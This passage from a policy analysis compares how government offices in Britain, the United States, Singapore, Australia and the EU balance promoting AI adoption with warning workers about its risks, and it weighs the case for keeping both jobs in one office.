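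Skills England is responsible for checking what the companies teach about risk. Its chair, Phil Smith, also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, which advises the government. According to Patel, the council's members include senior figures from the trade body techUK and from Multiverse, a training company that takes part in AI Skills Boost. Governments often use such councils to find out what employers need, but the arrangement gives the companies a regular chance to present their views. No privacy or security agency seems to have had an equivalent say over the lesson on risk.

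Narayan told the same committee that "the bulk of our focus has been on driving adoption and diffusion". Narayan was comparing adoption with inventing new models, so the remark doesn't show that ministers rank safety lower. Still, it fits the rest of the British evidence, in which nobody appears to have removed a warning under pressure. Officials wrote a thin standard, let companies teach to it and counted the completions. An office would behave this way if caution didn't help it meet its targets, or if it were short of time and money. The benchmark and the unasked survey question count against the second explanation, because fixing either would have taken little time or money.

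In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, but not because of any conflict of mandates. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that the government wanted to spread technology policy across departments. The business department took over AI adoption and preparedness. The UK government says the Cabinet Office received the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI.

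The separation is only partial. The Cabinet Office houses the institute, but it has also announced the Barnsley training projects and now publishes *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), independent proposals for speeding up adoption in key industries. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reports that Narayan works across both departments. The government's summary of the changes did not name AI Skills Boost among either department's responsibilities.

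### The United States

The Commerce Department's testing body has had three names since the start of 2025. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) has "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title and attributes the decision to President Trump's direction. Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. By October 2026 the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

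The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which described the centre's new role as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Harnessing AI and securing it are separate goals, and an official who needs companies to volunteer their models for testing has a reason not to annoy them.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

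Events since then support Carvao's view, though not decisively. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), which suggests that Congress still valued it. But its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre may have stopped because it was small and had no permanent leader, and some test results may be too sensitive to release.

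The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says the centre's officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

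Kratsios was one of the officials who signed America's AI Action Plan, which urged workplaces to adopt AI faster. The people who test AI models may therefore answer to someone whose success depends partly on adoption. Cairncross has more reason to be cautious, since a cyber director gets the blame for breaches. This is a strong case of political redirection, not of a mandate conflict. In the multitask model, an office neglects caution because it is rewarded more for its other goal, even though the politicians in charge want both. Here the president and the commerce secretary openly changed what they wanted, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same president.

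The Labor Department shows less clear signs of conflict than the faults in its course suggest. It wrote the lessons itself and put its name to one of the most specific warnings in any programme, a list of things never to share with a chatbot. An office that wanted to play down the risk of leaks would have left that list out. The contradiction between the list and the advice to paste in personal data looks more like poor editing, as the Princeton reviewers suspected.

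Two other choices are harder to explain as editing. The department left out its own framework's instruction to follow workplace AI policies, though including it would have taken one text message, and it ended the course by encouraging occasional users to use AI more. No one outside the department seems to have asked for either choice. Neither is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest that the writers saw greater use of AI as success.

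### Singapore

IMDA combines more roles than any other office on the list. It promotes AI to firms, approves the tools they can buy with grants, writes governance guidance and houses the Personal Data Protection Commission. If combining roles were enough to weaken caution, the effect should be clearest at IMDA.

Instead, the safety wording has grown, for example with the commission's July 2026 guidelines on telling people when their data trains AI. Techgoondu reports that the commission issued them because models might expose health or credit records and because data is hard to remove once a model has learned from it. The guidelines create work for the technology companies that IMDA is trying to attract, though the commission softened the demand by letting organisations choose how to tell people, for example in an app or on a web page. IMDA's chatbot "info cards" are voluntary.

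IMDA, which promotes AI adoption, also issued the most specific advice for everyday users, jointly with the Cyber Security Agency. Australia and Britain have nothing similar. The main evidence of a conflict is that the playbook for firms leaves this advice out. The programme's targets also count firms and workers, but not how many of them use AI carefully. The minister, Josephine Teo, said at the launch of the cards that information about chatbots usually exists but is "scattered across terms of service, privacy notices and other documents". Small firms have much the same problem finding the government's own advice on AI.

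The playbook has no rule on what staff may type into a chatbot. This is excusable for now because the playbook came out before the joint advisory, but timing will not explain the omission if the next edition has no such rule either.

### Australia

The industry department does well on measurement, the sign on which most other governments do badly. Its National AI Centre sponsored the 2025 Responsible AI Index, in which the average score fell by a point. Sponsoring an index whose score could fall suggests that the office cares about more than appearances.

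The edits to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard are less reassuring. In October 2025 it became the Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced "safety" with "adoption" in the title. Most of the cuts were made to simplify the text for smaller firms, and the wrong clause numbers were the result of haste.

One of the edits replaced a warning against overlooking AI's harms with a prompt to consider the downsides of not using AI. Simplification does not explain this change, because the new text is no shorter or easier to follow and draws attention to the opposite concern. One sentence in a long document is weak evidence, but the multitask model predicts this kind of change because it can happen without anyone intending it.

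As in Britain, the most usable warnings come from a security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The innocent explanation is more plausible here than in Britain, because the directorate published its guide after the Centre's guidance came out. The Centre also did not hand the writing of its guidance to a company that sells AI. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute in the same department as the Centre, but the institute focuses mainly on advanced AI, so it is unlikely to take over advising clinics or shops.

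### The European Union

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 to support the development and use of AI in Europe and to enforce the AI Act's rules on the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Regulators usually keep these two jobs apart. Because the office has power over companies, it resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission more than the advisory offices do.

The Commission has also come closest to removing a safety requirement for ordinary workplaces. In November 2025, a month after urging companies to adopt an "AI first policy", it proposed to abolish most firms' duty to provide AI literacy. The Commission reasonably objected that the duty was vague, but if it had thought the duty useful, it could have proposed to define it instead. The EU's 2030 target, for three-quarters of firms to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI, also measures only use.

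There is no public evidence that the AI Office itself asked for the change, and the Commission makes such proposals collectively. The office had been collecting examples of good AI training to help firms comply. So if there is a conflict, it lies in the Commission as a whole.

The European Parliament then limited the damage by insisting on keeping a duty, and the member states agreed to a weaker version of it. This is close to one of Biber's remedies, in which a second body can block the first one's decisions, and it worked even though the Commission had not been split. The national programmes in the other countries face no comparable check, because a ministry can rewrite a voluntary guide without asking a parliament.

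### The case for one office

Most people who learn about AI from a government course will see only the warnings it contains. If a million people take a course and one in twenty follows a link to a separate safety site, the site reaches 50,000 of them, while a warning in the first lesson reaches nearly everyone. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the government's own hub had about 66,000 registered learners by April 2026, although companies had delivered more than a million courses, most of which did not require the hub. A separate safety agency would be even less likely to reach those learners.

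A combined department can also share its experts. In April 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that the Government Digital Service consulted the AI Security Institute when evaluating the security of AI tools (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Both were part of DSIT at the time. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that DSIT could consider AI "in the round". After the break-up, the AI minister had responsibilities in two departments, and a third ran the digital service. Being in one department did not guarantee sharing, though, as the expertise never seems to have reached the team behind the public courses.

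Reorganising is also expensive and slow. Dunlop puts the cost of such changes at up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, matching salaries and lost working time. A consultant told Ball that no work with the government would get done before September or October. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko predicted in the House of Lords that the new business department would take 12 months to get going, "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurances that the AI Security Institute would keep its momentum. Reorganising is therefore a poor way to improve an office's warnings quickly.

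The most interesting argument is that if people avoid AI because they don't trust it, an office that makes AI safer, and can show that it has, will also meet its adoption target. British politicians in different roles accept that distrust holds back adoption. McDougall told MPs that businesses use AI widely but shallowly, partly because of "a trust issue". The Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs scrutinise public spending, discussed public trust in *Use of AI in government* (2025) under barriers to "safe and responsible AI adoption", next to old computer systems and missing skills.

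The argument is right about adoption but weaker on safety. The Melbourne survey of 47 countries found that workers who trusted AI more also checked it less. An office can earn trust by making people's use of AI safer or, more easily, by reassuring them. Both raise adoption, but reassurance alone makes overreliance worse. Trust helps to align the two mandates only if the public can tell which offices are making AI use safer and which are only offering reassurance.

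Carmi and colleagues cite an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 84% of the British public feared that the government would put its partnerships with big technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. Just over half (51%) did not trust those companies to act in the public interest, and even more distrusted the government. The 84% figure is about regulation, not training courses, but a worker with those fears who opens a free government course and finds that an AI company wrote it is unlikely to feel reassured. For an office that does both jobs, relying on vendors may therefore reduce the trust that is supposed to make the combination work.

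Moving the warnings from the adoption office to a separate regulator would weaken the pull towards promotion but not remove it. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many British regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth. The duty covers the data protection regulator, which under a 2025 law must also consider innovation and competition. These duties are mild. Regulators must consider growth but don't have to deliver it, and government guidance says they can't use the growth duty to excuse firms that break the law. The data protection regulator also has no published growth target, whereas DSIT published a target for course-takers. Even so, a regulator deciding how bluntly to warn small firms about a popular chatbot has to weigh the effect on business.
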